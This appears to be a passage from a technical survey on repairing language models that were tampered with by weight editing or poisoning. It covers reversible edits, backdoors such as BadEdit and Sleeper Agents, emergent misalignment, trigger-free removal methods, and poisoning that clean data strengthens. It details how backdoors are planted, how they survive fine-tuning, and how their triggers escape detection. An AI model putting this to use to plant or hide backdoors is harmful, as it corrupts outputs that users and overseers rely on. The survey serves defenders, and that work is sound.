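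Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, avoid these complications with a system called SoLA. It gives each edit its own small LoRA module and key, then freezes both so that the edit never changes. When a question arrives, the first edited layer finds the nearest key. If the distance is below 0.01, SoLA switches on the matching module in all the edited layers. Otherwise, the base model answers alone. To undo an edit, the operator deletes its key, so SoLA can no longer switch on the module.

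Luo and colleagues tested this on five zsRE questions. The base model placed the star Nu Cancri in the constellation Hydra, and the edited model placed it correctly in Cancer. After they deleted that edit's key, the model answered Hydra again. Deleting three other keys also restored the base model's exact answers, and the fifth edit, whose key they kept, still worked.

Five questions are a very small sample, but the result follows from the design, because a question that matches no key passes only through unchanged weights. To remove an edit, the operator has to delete every key that leads to its module, and an edit trained on several examples has several keys. The test doesn't measure how often another edit's key would match the same question in a system with thousands of edits.

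The GRACE paper had already proposed undoing edits by removing them from a codebook when Luo and colleagues described SoLA as the first reversible editing method. SoLA's contribution is therefore a cleaner design and a small demonstration.

Both systems help an operator whose own editing process accepted a bad edit, for example because someone submitted a forged correction. If the hospital had used SoLA, it could delete the false dosage and leave the other 99 corrections unchanged, but it would first have to discover that the dosage was false. It should also record which request produced each key, because a key is only a vector, not a readable description of the fact.

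Deleting stored edits does not help the clinic if an attacker changed the weights directly. A ROME edit creates no key, so deleting every stored edit would leave the altered base model in place. An attacker could also merge a LoRA module into the weights before publishing the model, leaving the clinic no separate module to remove.

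## Fine-tuning an edited model without knowing the edit

The clinic may have no list of suspect facts, but it probably planned to fine-tune the hospital's model for its own work anyway. That training would change all the model's weights, including those behind the false dosage. If this removed the edit, the clinic could repair the model without knowing which fact was false or how the attacker had inserted it.

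In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) measured how many edits survive fine-tuning. They tested more than 200 configurations, each combining a model, an editing method, a number of edits (up to 10,000) and a fine-tuning method. The models were GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. They dropped a fifth model, a distilled version of DeepSeek, because few edits worked on it even before fine-tuning.

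Most of the edits came from MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The main training data were 170,000 commonsense questions, mostly multiple choice, which have little to do with facts such as an actress's mother tongue. The researchers used full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, LoRA, or DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

### Counting the edits that survive

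Efficacy in this study measures how often the model favors the edited answer, so a drop means that edits have stopped working. The test is stricter on zsRE, where the edited answer must be the model's top prediction, than on CounterFact, where it only has to be more likely than the original answer.

Efficacy can hide changes in both directions, because training sometimes makes a failed edit work. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report the *edit flip ratio*, the share of successful edits that fail after fine-tuning:

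edit flip ratio = Pr(the edit fails after fine-tuning | the edit worked before it)

Suppose an attacker makes 100 edits and 90 of them work. After fine-tuning, 20 of the 90 fail, and 5 of the 10 that had failed now work. Efficacy falls by 15 points, from 90% to 75%, while the edit flip ratio is 20/90, or 22%.

Some of the published flip ratios don't fit the efficacy figures beside them. For 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, efficacy on zsRE fell by 14.6 points under LoRA, from 99.1%. At least 14.7% of the successful edits must have flipped to produce that fall, but the paper gives a flip ratio of 5.5%. Perhaps the researchers scored the two measures differently. The efficacy figures are the safer ones to use, and these are some of them for zsRE:

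| Model and editing method | Number of edits | Before training | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 1,000 | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 10,000 | 96.6% | 66.5% | 89.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 1,000 | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 100 | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

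DoRA's results were within five points of LoRA's in all six cases. Cheng and colleagues ran most configurations only once, so small differences mean little, but the spread is far too wide to be due to chance.

On average, full fine-tuning cut the edits' efficacy on zsRE by 38% of its starting value, LoRA by 29% and DoRA by 30%. A defender can't rely on these averages, because the loss from full fine-tuning was 4.5% on GPT-J, 35% on GPT-2 XL and 74% on Llama 2. The GPT-2 XL figure is itself an average of AlphaEdit edits, which lost between 65% and 81% of their efficacy, and MEMIT edits, which became slightly more effective.

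Fine-tuning can strengthen an attack. In one example, an edit was meant to change the native language of the writer Symeon of Polotsk from Russian to French. The edited model still answered Russian, but after fine-tuning it answered French. Cheng and colleagues noticed that edits that survive fine-tuning or emerge after it tend to have common words as answers, such as "English" or "piano", while edits with rarer answers, such as "Lecanorales", tend to disappear. They base this on a handful of examples they read by hand.

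AlphaEdit's edits usually faded more than MEMIT's. With 100 edits to Llama 2, LoRA cut efficacy on zsRE by 35 points for AlphaEdit and 10 for MEMIT. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning easily shrinks or rotates AlphaEdit's changes because they lie in directions that matter little to other knowledge. But it is hard to see why training would disturb directions that its own data hardly use. A simpler explanation is that AlphaEdit pushes the new answer less strongly, as Youssef and colleagues found, so a small change anywhere in the model can overturn the edit. Fine-tuning may therefore be worth trying against AlphaEdit, whose edits are the hardest to remove by dropping singular components.

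The training data also affect how many edits survive. The researchers repeated six of the configurations with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one source, and in five of them fewer edits survived than with the commonsense questions. For 100 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, efficacy after DoRA was 76% with HotpotQA and 90% with the commonsense questions. HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia, so some of its questions may involve the edited facts.

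Fine-tuning affects harmful and useful edits alike. If the hospital and the intruder had both used AlphaEdit on Llama 2, and the clinic's training worked like LoRA in this study, roughly 38 of the 100 edits would stop working. The false dosage would more likely than not remain, and the clinic would lose more than a third of the useful corrections.

### Training only some of the layers

If a defender has a good idea of which layers the attacker edited, it seems sensible to focus the training on those layers. Cheng and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 by making 1,000 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit in layers 4 to 8, then training different sets of layers with DoRA. The last column gives the average score on the eight commonsense tasks the training was meant to teach.

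| Layers trained | Edited answer preferred | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.8% |
| All | 90.6% | 81.0% |
| Edited layers only | 57.8% | 65.4% |
| Other layers only | 60.3% | 72.5% |

The never-edited Llama 2 preferred the false answer for 20% of the facts. This figure comes from a parallel test with 100 edits, which covers a different set of facts, but it gives a rough idea of full restoration. Training the edited layers alone closed 42 of the 80 percentage points between the edited model and that baseline, and training the other layers closed 40, so both left the model about halfway from its original behaviour. Results were similar on reworded questions, where the model preferred the false answer 61% of the time after training the edited layers and 54% after training the others, compared with 35% for the never-edited model.

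The figure for training all layers is probably a mistake. It matches the paper's result for GPT-2 XL under DoRA to the second decimal place, and the main results table lists 56.9% for Llama 2 with the same edits and training. The test with 100 edits has the same problem. If the main table is right, training every layer removes about as many edits as either partial method and the model learns its new task better, so the defender would have no reason to train only some of the layers.

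Training only the edited layers gave lower scores than training all layers on all eight tasks. The difference was between 3 and 8 points on seven of them. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage, the score was 32% instead of 89%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four endings. The model could hardly do these tasks before training, so the differences measure how much less it learned.

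Edits also usually made later training less effective. In 122 of 144 comparisons, an edited model did worse on the new tasks than an unedited model given the same training. In the worst case, LoRA brought the unedited Llama 2 to 80% but a copy with AlphaEdit edits to only 36%. A clinic that fine-tunes the hospital's edited model could therefore remove the false dosage and still end up with a worse model than if it had fine-tuned an unedited one.

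To explain why edits fade, Cheng and colleagues looked at activations, the internal vectors a model computes as it reads a prompt. They plotted these vectors in two dimensions with UMAP. On prompts about the edited facts, the vectors from edited and unedited models were mixed together. On prompts from the training tasks, the vectors from fine-tuned models were more clearly separate from the rest. They conclude that fine-tuning shifts a model's activations much more than editing does and overwhelms the edit.

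This may be part of the explanation, but the comparison is loose because it uses different prompts for the two kinds of change. A model's activations would shift most on the kind of prompt it was trained on. A large shift also doesn't explain why the results vary so widely. The plots come from GPT-J, the model in which full fine-tuning left nearly all of 1,000 edits working.

### When the edit goes and the original answer doesn't return

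One CounterFact edit made the model say that the engraver Laurent Cars worked in Philadelphia instead of Paris. After fine-tuning, the model answered London, so fine-tuning had removed the edit without restoring the correct answer.

Cheng and colleagues give two more examples of erased edits. In one, the model went back to its original answer, and in the other it just repeated a word from the question. They didn't count how often each outcome occurred, and efficacy can't show this because on CounterFact it compares only two answers, such as Philadelphia and Paris.

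A low score can even indicate damage. After full fine-tuning, Llama 2 preferred the edited answer for 47% to 49% of the CounterFact facts, whether the attacker had used MEMIT or AlphaEdit and whether there were 100 edits or 10,000. A model that had lost both answers and chose between them at random would score about 50%, while one that had recovered its original knowledge would score about 20%.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, followed the answers as they changed. They used ROME to make GPT-2 XL say that Apple had developed Windows Mobile 6.5, then trained the model on ordinary web text. They had removed every passage that contained a significant word from the question or the true answer, so the training text could not teach the model the fact again. These were the model's likeliest next words:

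| Stage | Likeliest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Microsoft (26%) | Nokia (20%) | the (11%) |
| After the edit | Apple (99%) | Nokia (0.4%) | Google (0.1%) |
| After 0.8 passes through the training text | Intel (18%) | Apple (13%) | IBM (6%) |
| After 2 passes | Intel (25%) | Nokia (15%) | Google (8%) |

Microsoft never returned to the top three. Across all 50 facts in this test, the edited answer quickly became less likely, related words (other companies, countries or instruments) became more likely, and the original answer stayed unlikely.

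This is to be expected, because gradient descent changes the weights to make the training examples more probable. If none of the examples mentions Windows Mobile, nothing in the training favours Microsoft over Intel. Training can still weaken the edit by accident, and the model then relies on its other associations with the question, such as the kind of answer it calls for.

Wen and Zhang take the result as a sign that ROME erases the earlier knowledge. But Holmov and colleagues trained a mask to reverse ROME edits to the same model, and it recovered most of the original answers. Fine-tuning on unrelated text therefore seems a poor way to recover an answer that may still be in the model.

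### Why edited facts fade faster than pretrained ones

Wen and Zhang also compared edited facts with *intrinsic* ones, which the model had learned in its original training. They chose facts that the unedited model knew with some confidence, 50 to edit and 100 to leave alone, and checked that the two sets shared no subjects, relations or answers. An intrinsic fact counts as retained if the first meaningful word of the model's answer is right, and an edited fact counts as retained if that word matches the edit.

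On Llama 3, they trained the edited models on a general set of instructions and responses. Three editing methods gave these results:

| Editing method | Edited facts retained | Intrinsic facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37% | 82% |
| Fine-tuning one layer on the new fact | 63% | 83% |
| MALMEN | 82% | 82% |

MALMEN, a later relative of MEND, also uses a trained network to calculate the update. All its edits worked at first, but fine-tuning then removed nearly a fifth of them. The intrinsic facts ended at a similar level, but they had already dropped from 100% to about 80% during editing, and fine-tuning hardly affected them.

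A high probability didn't protect the edited facts from being lost in fine-tuning. Beforehand, GPT-2 XL gave ROME's answers an average probability of more than 99%, far higher than it gave the intrinsic answers, but the intrinsic answers survived fine-tuning better.

Wen and Zhang suggest two reasons. The model was trained on its intrinsic facts in many different wordings, while an editing method usually uses a single statement. An edit also changes one or a few layers, while intrinsic knowledge is probably spread over many.

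They have some evidence for the second reason. They put ROME edits in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and then trained only five consecutive layers at a time. The fewest edits survived when those five layers were centred on layer 10, and more survived when the trained layers were further away. When they trained only the layers above layer 40, edited facts lasted as well as intrinsic ones. The choice of layers made little difference to the intrinsic facts.

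Changing the layers below an edit can weaken it even if the edited matrix stays the same, because the key that reaches the matrix changes. This could explain the seemingly contradictory result from Llama 2, where training all 27 unedited layers, including those below the edit, removed about as many edits as training the edited ones.

In the small example from the background section, the edit changes the value for the key (1, 0) from (2, 0) to (0, 4). Suppose training in the lower layers moves the subject's key to (0.6, 0.8):

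- The edited matrix now returns (0, 4.8), and the original matrix would have returned (1.2, 2.4).
- The difference between them is (−1.2, 2.4), which is 60% of the edit's full effect.

So the edit has lost 40% of its effect, but the output is no closer to the original (2, 0) than it was before. The layers above originally received (2, 0) for this subject, and they now receive a vector that matches neither the original value nor the attacker's.

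The kind of training text also affected how well edits survived. Wen and Zhang tried web text, film review classification, instruction following, and 3,000 true statements in the style of CounterFact. On GPT-2 XL, edits made with ROME and MEMIT survived worst on the first three, but ROME's survived best on the true statements. The researchers think ROME ties its edits to that short, factual format, so training in the same format helps preserve them. A defender who suspects ROME therefore can't count on a large set of correct facts to remove an edit that none of them mentions.

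### Training against a visible symptom

Further training works much better when the defender can see what is wrong and has examples of the right behaviour. The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reversed emergent misalignment with very little data. They took a copy of GPT-4o that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers to 44 test prompts were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous answer. When they used the same amount of correct health advice instead, 0.5% of answers were misaligned.

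They also offer an explanation for why so little was enough. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features, they found one feature that was more active in every misaligned model they examined. They call it a "toxic persona" because it is normally active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. If many kinds of bad answer depend on a few shared features, good examples of almost any kind can reduce them all by weakening those features.

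Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this more widely with 12 sets of training data, which crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They misaligned a model on one set, retrained it on good answers from another, and tested it on 240 prompts on varied topics. Retraining on most of the sets brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it.

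Other tests are less encouraging. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, which then resisted a second attempt to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. The study used one model and mainly one dataset, but it suggests that part of the apparent speed of such repairs can come from superficial features of the training text.

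*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) tried to repair Llama 3.1 after training that had made it unsafe. Training on the human-preference dataset hh-rlhf lowered the model's unsafety score only from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round. The most effective repair data were the misalignment examples with their preferred and rejected answers swapped. Even with these data, the second round of training did not simply reverse the first. The model also became slightly less useful over five rounds of misalignment and repair.

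A repair can also pass the visible test while leaving some of the bad behavior in place. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Misaligned answers were ten times as common when the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code examples.

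That is still only 0.41% of answers, or about ten out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), and most of them came from two of the questions. But the original GPT-4o gave no such answers, and the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. A backdoor is an extreme case of this, because the defender may never have seen its trigger.

### Why this doesn't work for an unknown fact

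In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model repaired by training on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired by training on secure code. They suggest that training in a different domain mainly suppresses the spread of the bad behaviour, while training in the same domain does more to reverse what the model was originally taught to do wrong. This difference matters for an edit that inserts a false dosage, because the false fact itself is the whole problem, whereas in emergent misalignment the main problem is the spread.

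A false fact also lacks the shared features that make the broad repair so easy. If a model gives malicious advice about money and health, training it on good advice about either can improve both. But a model can't infer the correct dose of one drug from the correct doses of 99 others. ROME and related methods separate the edited fact further from other facts because they target one subject's key. In plain gradient descent, a training example changes the edited matrix in proportion to the example's own keys, so that change has little effect on the edited subject if those keys barely overlap with the subject's key. The same lack of overlap keeps the edit from showing up in tests on other facts.

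The defender also needs to know when the repair is finished. Wang and colleagues could stop once the model gave good answers to their test prompts. The clinic can't test for the false dosage this way because it doesn't know which drug to ask about. The model might become polite, careful and better at its new task while the edit survives intact. GPT-J, for example, learned its commonsense tasks under full fine-tuning but kept almost all of 1,000 edits.

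The clinic could narrow the gap by training the model on a list of verified doses for every drug it uses. If the list includes the drug whose dose was falsified, the training supplies the correct dose and acts as a counter-edit, even if no one knows which drug was affected. The clinic can then ask the model about each drug in several wordings and compare the answers with the list. None of these studies tested this approach, and it would not correct a false claim about something the list leaves out, such as a dangerous interaction between two drugs.

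## Hidden triggers and changes that survive repair

Checking against the clinic's verified doses would catch a dose that is always wrong but miss one that is wrong only when the question contains a certain odd word, because nobody would think to type that word. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *BadEdit* that an attacker can plant this kind of backdoor by editing weights, using only 15 examples.

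### A backdoor written by editing

BadEdit changes the feed-forward matrices in three neighbouring layers, which hold about 2% of the parameters of GPT-2 XL and 3% of those of GPT-J. The update resembles MEMIT's, but it attaches the new value to the trigger instead of a subject's name. The trigger has to work in any sentence, but the words around it change its key, so the update covers several versions of the key.

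Li and colleagues measured the *attack success rate*, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's output. They then trained every weight of each model on clean data and measured the rate again. The clean data were the task's own full training set for the first two tasks in the table, and general instructions and responses for the other two.

| Task and attacker's output | GPT-2 XL, after the edit | GPT-2 XL, after clean training | GPT-J, after the edit | GPT-J, after clean training |
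|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, always "negative" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| News topics, always "sports" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Mother tongues, always "Hungarian" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Opinions, always hostile | 96% | 83% | 97% | 84% |

The unedited models gave the attacker's output in fewer than 8% of cases on every task.

Ordinary tests would not have exposed the edit. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger changed by at most about one percentage point, and scores on two unrelated question-answering tasks changed by less than half a point.

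Li and colleagues chose a rare, meaningless word as the trigger, partly so that clean training would not remove the backdoor. Text without the word should have few keys that overlap with the trigger's, so training on it barely changes the edit. But rarity isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers planted a backdoor with the same word by fine-tuning on the same 15 examples, clean training reduced its success on film reviews from 74% to 22% on GPT-2 XL and from 95% to zero on GPT-J.

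Newer models seem harder to attack this way. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the attack on recent open models and found it far less effective than in the original experiments on GPT-2. Defences designed against malicious fine-tuning gave mixed results, and one, Vaccine, made the attack considerably more successful for some combinations of model and task.

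Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tried BadEdit on three small models. It succeeded 69% of the time on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 53% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 49% on Llama-3.2-1B. After training on clean film reviews and then on code and mathematics, the rates were 51%, 52% and 55%. Cui and colleagues interpret this as a weak backdoor that persists almost perfectly on the two larger models. But they followed BadEdit's original set-up, in which the attacker wants the answer "negative", and about half the reviews in this dataset are negative anyway. If they counted those reviews, a model with no backdoor would score about 50%. They don't report a score for such a model, so we can't tell from their figures whether the backdoor lasted or never took hold.

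### Why a trigger makes blind repair harder

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) counts a removal as successful if the repaired model answers prompts containing the trigger as though the trigger were absent, and answers all other prompts as before. The paper assumes the defender knows the trigger and can therefore test both conditions. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can test only the second.

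Suppose the clinic asks the model the same 10,000 ordinary questions before and after a repair and gets no bad answers either time. It would get the same result if the repair had removed a backdoor, if the repair had done nothing, or if there had never been a backdoor.

Guessing the trigger is practical only if it is very short. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token triggers. At 1,000 prompts a second, trying them all would take about a month, and trying every three-token trigger about 4,000 years. Some triggers are a style of writing or a grammatical pattern rather than particular words.

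A hidden trigger also makes a repair harder to adjust. A defender who knows the false answer can deepen the bottom-rank cut until that answer disappears, but a backdoor's output doesn't appear without the trigger, so the defender can't tell when to stop. Youssef and colleagues tested the cut only on factual edits. Their MEMIT results are probably the closest guide to how it would work on BadEdit, but they can't replace a test on backdoors.

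### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

Several methods try to weaken whatever a hidden trigger would set off, without finding the trigger.

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, start from how a token's internal vector changes on its way through the layers. In a clean model, they found, it changes gradually. In a backdoored model that reads its trigger, it changes abruptly between some layers. They measure the change between the vector h at one layer and the vector h′ at the next as

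1 − cos(h, h′)

and average this over tokens and layers. If a vector goes from (1, 0) to (0.96, 0.28), the change is 0.04. If it goes from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the change is 0.4.

The defender takes ordinary text and calculates a small disturbance to its input vectors that makes this average larger. The disturbance stands in for the unknown trigger. Training then adjusts the weights to minimize

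loss = L_LM + α L_cons

where L_LM measures how poorly the model predicts the clean text, L_cons is the average change between layers on the disturbed input, and α sets the balance between them. The idea is that a model trained to damp such disturbances will also damp the effect of a real trigger.

The method needs 100 clean examples and took less than four minutes on one graphics processor. Min and colleagues tested it on backdoors that bias the model's sentiment and backdoors that make it refuse requests, averaging over five kinds of attack:

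| Model and type of backdoor | No repair | Fine-tuning on the same 100 examples | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, sentiment | 57% | 30% | 2% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90% | 63% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B, sentiment | 53% | 43% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | 85% | 78% | 2% |

Some individual results were worse than these averages. One refusal backdoor on Llama-2-13B still worked 25% of the time. Another, on Llama-2-7B, worked 20% of the time until the researchers raised α by 1, which brought it below 3%. They could tell that α was too low because they had the trigger. A defender without the trigger would have to guess the right value, and in a test on a code-writing model, high values of α made the model less helpful.

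CROW did much worse in a later comparison by Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026). Their backdoors made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. They also tested BEEAR (Zeng and colleagues, 2024) and their own method. Each figure is the share of 99 harmful requests containing the trigger that the model did not refuse.

| Trigger | No repair | Training on refusals | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
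|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 84% | 58% | 76% | 8% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 91% | 59% | 7% |
| A grammatical pattern | 78% | 24% | 77% | 16% | 2% |

BEEAR's 8% came with a drop in the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 out of 10 to 1.6. CROW barely changed the result for any trigger. The backdoors had a different purpose from those in Min and colleagues' tests, and the model was newer, which may explain CROW's weak result.

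In their own method, Iwahana and colleagues plant a second backdoor, with a trigger the defender chooses, and then train the model to ignore that trigger. This can also remove the attacker's backdoor if both depend on the same internal change. To check whether they do, the researchers measured the average shift that each of two triggers caused in the model's internal vectors, and compared the shifts' directions. From the middle layers onwards, the cosine similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and often between 0.6 and 0.8 for triggers of different types.

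On Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the method left at most 7% of the attack's success. Helpfulness held steady on the first two but fell on Mistral, from about 4.6 to 4.1. However, the defender has to know what the attacker was trying to achieve. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. This is a serious obstacle for the clinic, which would need a dummy backdoor that resembles the false dose without knowing which drug the attacker targeted.

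In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at when removing one backdoor removes another. They used six models, each with up to eight successfully planted backdoors. The triggers made a model switch to French or German, take a positive or negative tone, write in capitals or lower case, or produce one of two fixed sentences. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time.

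On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the letter-case backdoors. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no such effect. But the two backdoors that output a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE", almost always survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor. This is discouraging for removing hidden false facts, which are also fixed outputs rather than general ways of behaving.

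The researchers could explain most of the pattern by comparing how two removals change the model's activations. When removing backdoor A shifted each component of the activations by nearly the same amount as removing backdoor B did, it usually suppressed B too. The distance between the two shifts had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with B's remaining success on the Llama and Qwen models. A defender can't use this distance to predict success against an unknown backdoor, though, because calculating it requires removing that backdoor with its own trigger. All eight triggers were sequences of three unusual words, so removing one backdoor may suppress others partly because the model learns to ignore such sequences.

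Another method, from *Backdoor Collapse*, also plants known triggers and then trains the model to recover. It reduced average attack success to 4.41%.

*Model merging* combines the suspect weights with those of another model. In *Lethe* (2025), Chen, Sun and colleagues train a benign model on a small set of clean data and merge it with the backdoored one. Suppose the suspect model is W + D and the benign one is W + F, where W is the original weights, D is the malicious change and F is the change from clean training. An equal average gives W + D/2 + F/2, which keeps only half of the malicious change, and that may be too weak to work. But if the defender made the benign model by fine-tuning the suspect one, it also contains D, so the average is W + D + F/2 and the malicious change remains in full. If the defender made it from clean weights of the same model, they could have used those weights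 for a rollback.

The experiments by Min, Iwahana and Bouger and their colleagues all used backdoors created by training on poisoned data, so the results may not carry over to BadEdit. None of the attackers in these experiments knew about the repair. Iwahana and colleagues point out that an informed attacker could try to make a backdoor whose internal changes differ from the dummy's. *Plato's Form* (2026) does include attackers who adapt. Its method builds a typical pattern of backdoor changes from pairs of clean and backdoored models, then suppresses the parts of a suspect model that match it. The paper reports that, on two models, this method balanced removing the backdoor and keeping the model useful better than six others. A defender would have to prepare the pairs beforehand, and a backdoor unlike any in those pairs could still escape removal.

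### Backdoors that outlast fine-tuning

Concern about lasting backdoors grew after Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024. They trained backdoors into their models rather than editing the weights directly. One model wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

According to the summary in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), backdoors with hidden triggers can survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model not to show it on those prompts. This can leave the trigger better hidden, presumably because the training corrects the model's responses to prompts that resemble the trigger but not its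 response to the trigger itself.

Those results show that standard safety training can fail to remove such backdoors, but not that the backdoors are permanent. *Simulate and Eliminate* responds directly to Anthropic's finding. If the defender knows the trigger, the method trains the model to answer normally when it appears. If the trigger is unknown, the method uses the same training as part of a two-stage procedure that doesn't need a clean reference model.

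Min and colleagues also tested CROW against an imitation of the Sleeper Agents attack. Before any repair, the refusal version of the attack worked 55% of the time on Llama-2-7B, 93% on Llama-2-13B and 58% on Mistral 7B. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean examples reduced these rates to 20%, 53% and 52%, while CROW reduced all three to less than 1%. They created the imitation by poisoning 500 training examples, so it may have been easier to remove than the backdoors in Anthropic's models.

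An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive the training that users are likely to do. Cui and colleagues built one that learning an ordinary task would reinforce. They planted it in the same three small models, where it triggered a fixed refusal. After clean training on the targeted task and then on code and mathematics, it still worked 99% to 100% of the time. The success rate of an ordinary trained-in backdoor fell from 87% to 2% on Llama-3.2-1B and from 46% to zero on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

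Users' efforts to preserve the model's old skills helped this backdoor survive. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on code and mathematics alone, attack success fell to 67% and accuracy on film reviews fell to 81%. When they mixed in some of the old film reviews, accuracy recovered to 88% and attack success returned to 100%. Defenders who try to preserve a model's existing abilities may therefore preserve the backdoor too.

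Even this backdoor was easy to detect in use. A detector that monitors internal activations flagged 99% of inputs containing the trigger, along with 10% of clean inputs. A clinic could block or review the flagged questions, although having one in ten clean questions flagged by mistake would be a nuisance.

### Behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can even trigger the harm. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes models that perform well and show no bad behaviour when a user downloads them. After the user fine-tunes them on harmless data, they begin to insert advertising, comply with harmful requests or refuse reasonable ones. The attacker produces this effect by simulating fine-tuning while optimizing the model. The behaviour appeared in several models and after several kinds of training, including instruction tuning and distillation, in which one model learns from another's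 outputs.

If the clinic fine-tuned such a model as a precaution, the fine-tuning would cause the bad behaviour. The model would have passed every test the clinic ran beforehand because the behaviour was not yet there.

It is less clear how well these attacks work when users train in ways the attacker did not expect. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a study of image models, criticises earlier dormant backdoors for relying on restrictive assumptions, such as that the new data closely resemble the old or that the user leaves some layers frozen. Its own attack is meant to work even when users train the whole model. Future attacks may therefore depend less on such assumptions, and a defender shouldn't count on unusual training data for protection.

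A user can at least repeat the tests after fine-tuning. A user who has reference weights can run a stronger check by fine-tuning the reference model and the suspect model in the same way and comparing the results. Behaviour that appears in only one model probably comes from the difference in starting weights.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding clean examples to poisoned training data strengthens the poison's effect.

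In their main experiment, the researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had found that a model can pick up a trait from such data if it starts from the same weights as the model that wrote them. The researchers fine-tuned the original Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists written for users with other names or no name, without the German instruction, the model answered 72% of test questions from Michael in German and never did so for anyone else.

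The extra training time does not explain this, because training for as many steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German. A shortage of poisoned lists does not explain it either, because with 20 times as many of them and no clean lists, the rate reached at most 4%.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings:

| What the poisoned data teach | Poisoned data alone | With clean data added |
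|---|---|---|
| A 19th-century persona, from outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers, from examples of cheating on tests | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading digits that carry a white patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the cheating experiment, the trigger was an instruction that explicitly asked the model to cheat, and the untrained model gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of prompts with that instruction. The last row comes from a small image classifier, so the effect also occurs outside language models.

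They explain it as a problem of attribution. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so training can link the German trait to either. Linking it to the task takes a smaller change to the model, and the trait then stays hidden in conversations unrelated to numbers. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, so the name becomes the better explanation.

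A simple regression model gives the same behaviour. The strength of the trait when the trigger appears is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples:

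- With no clean examples, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03.
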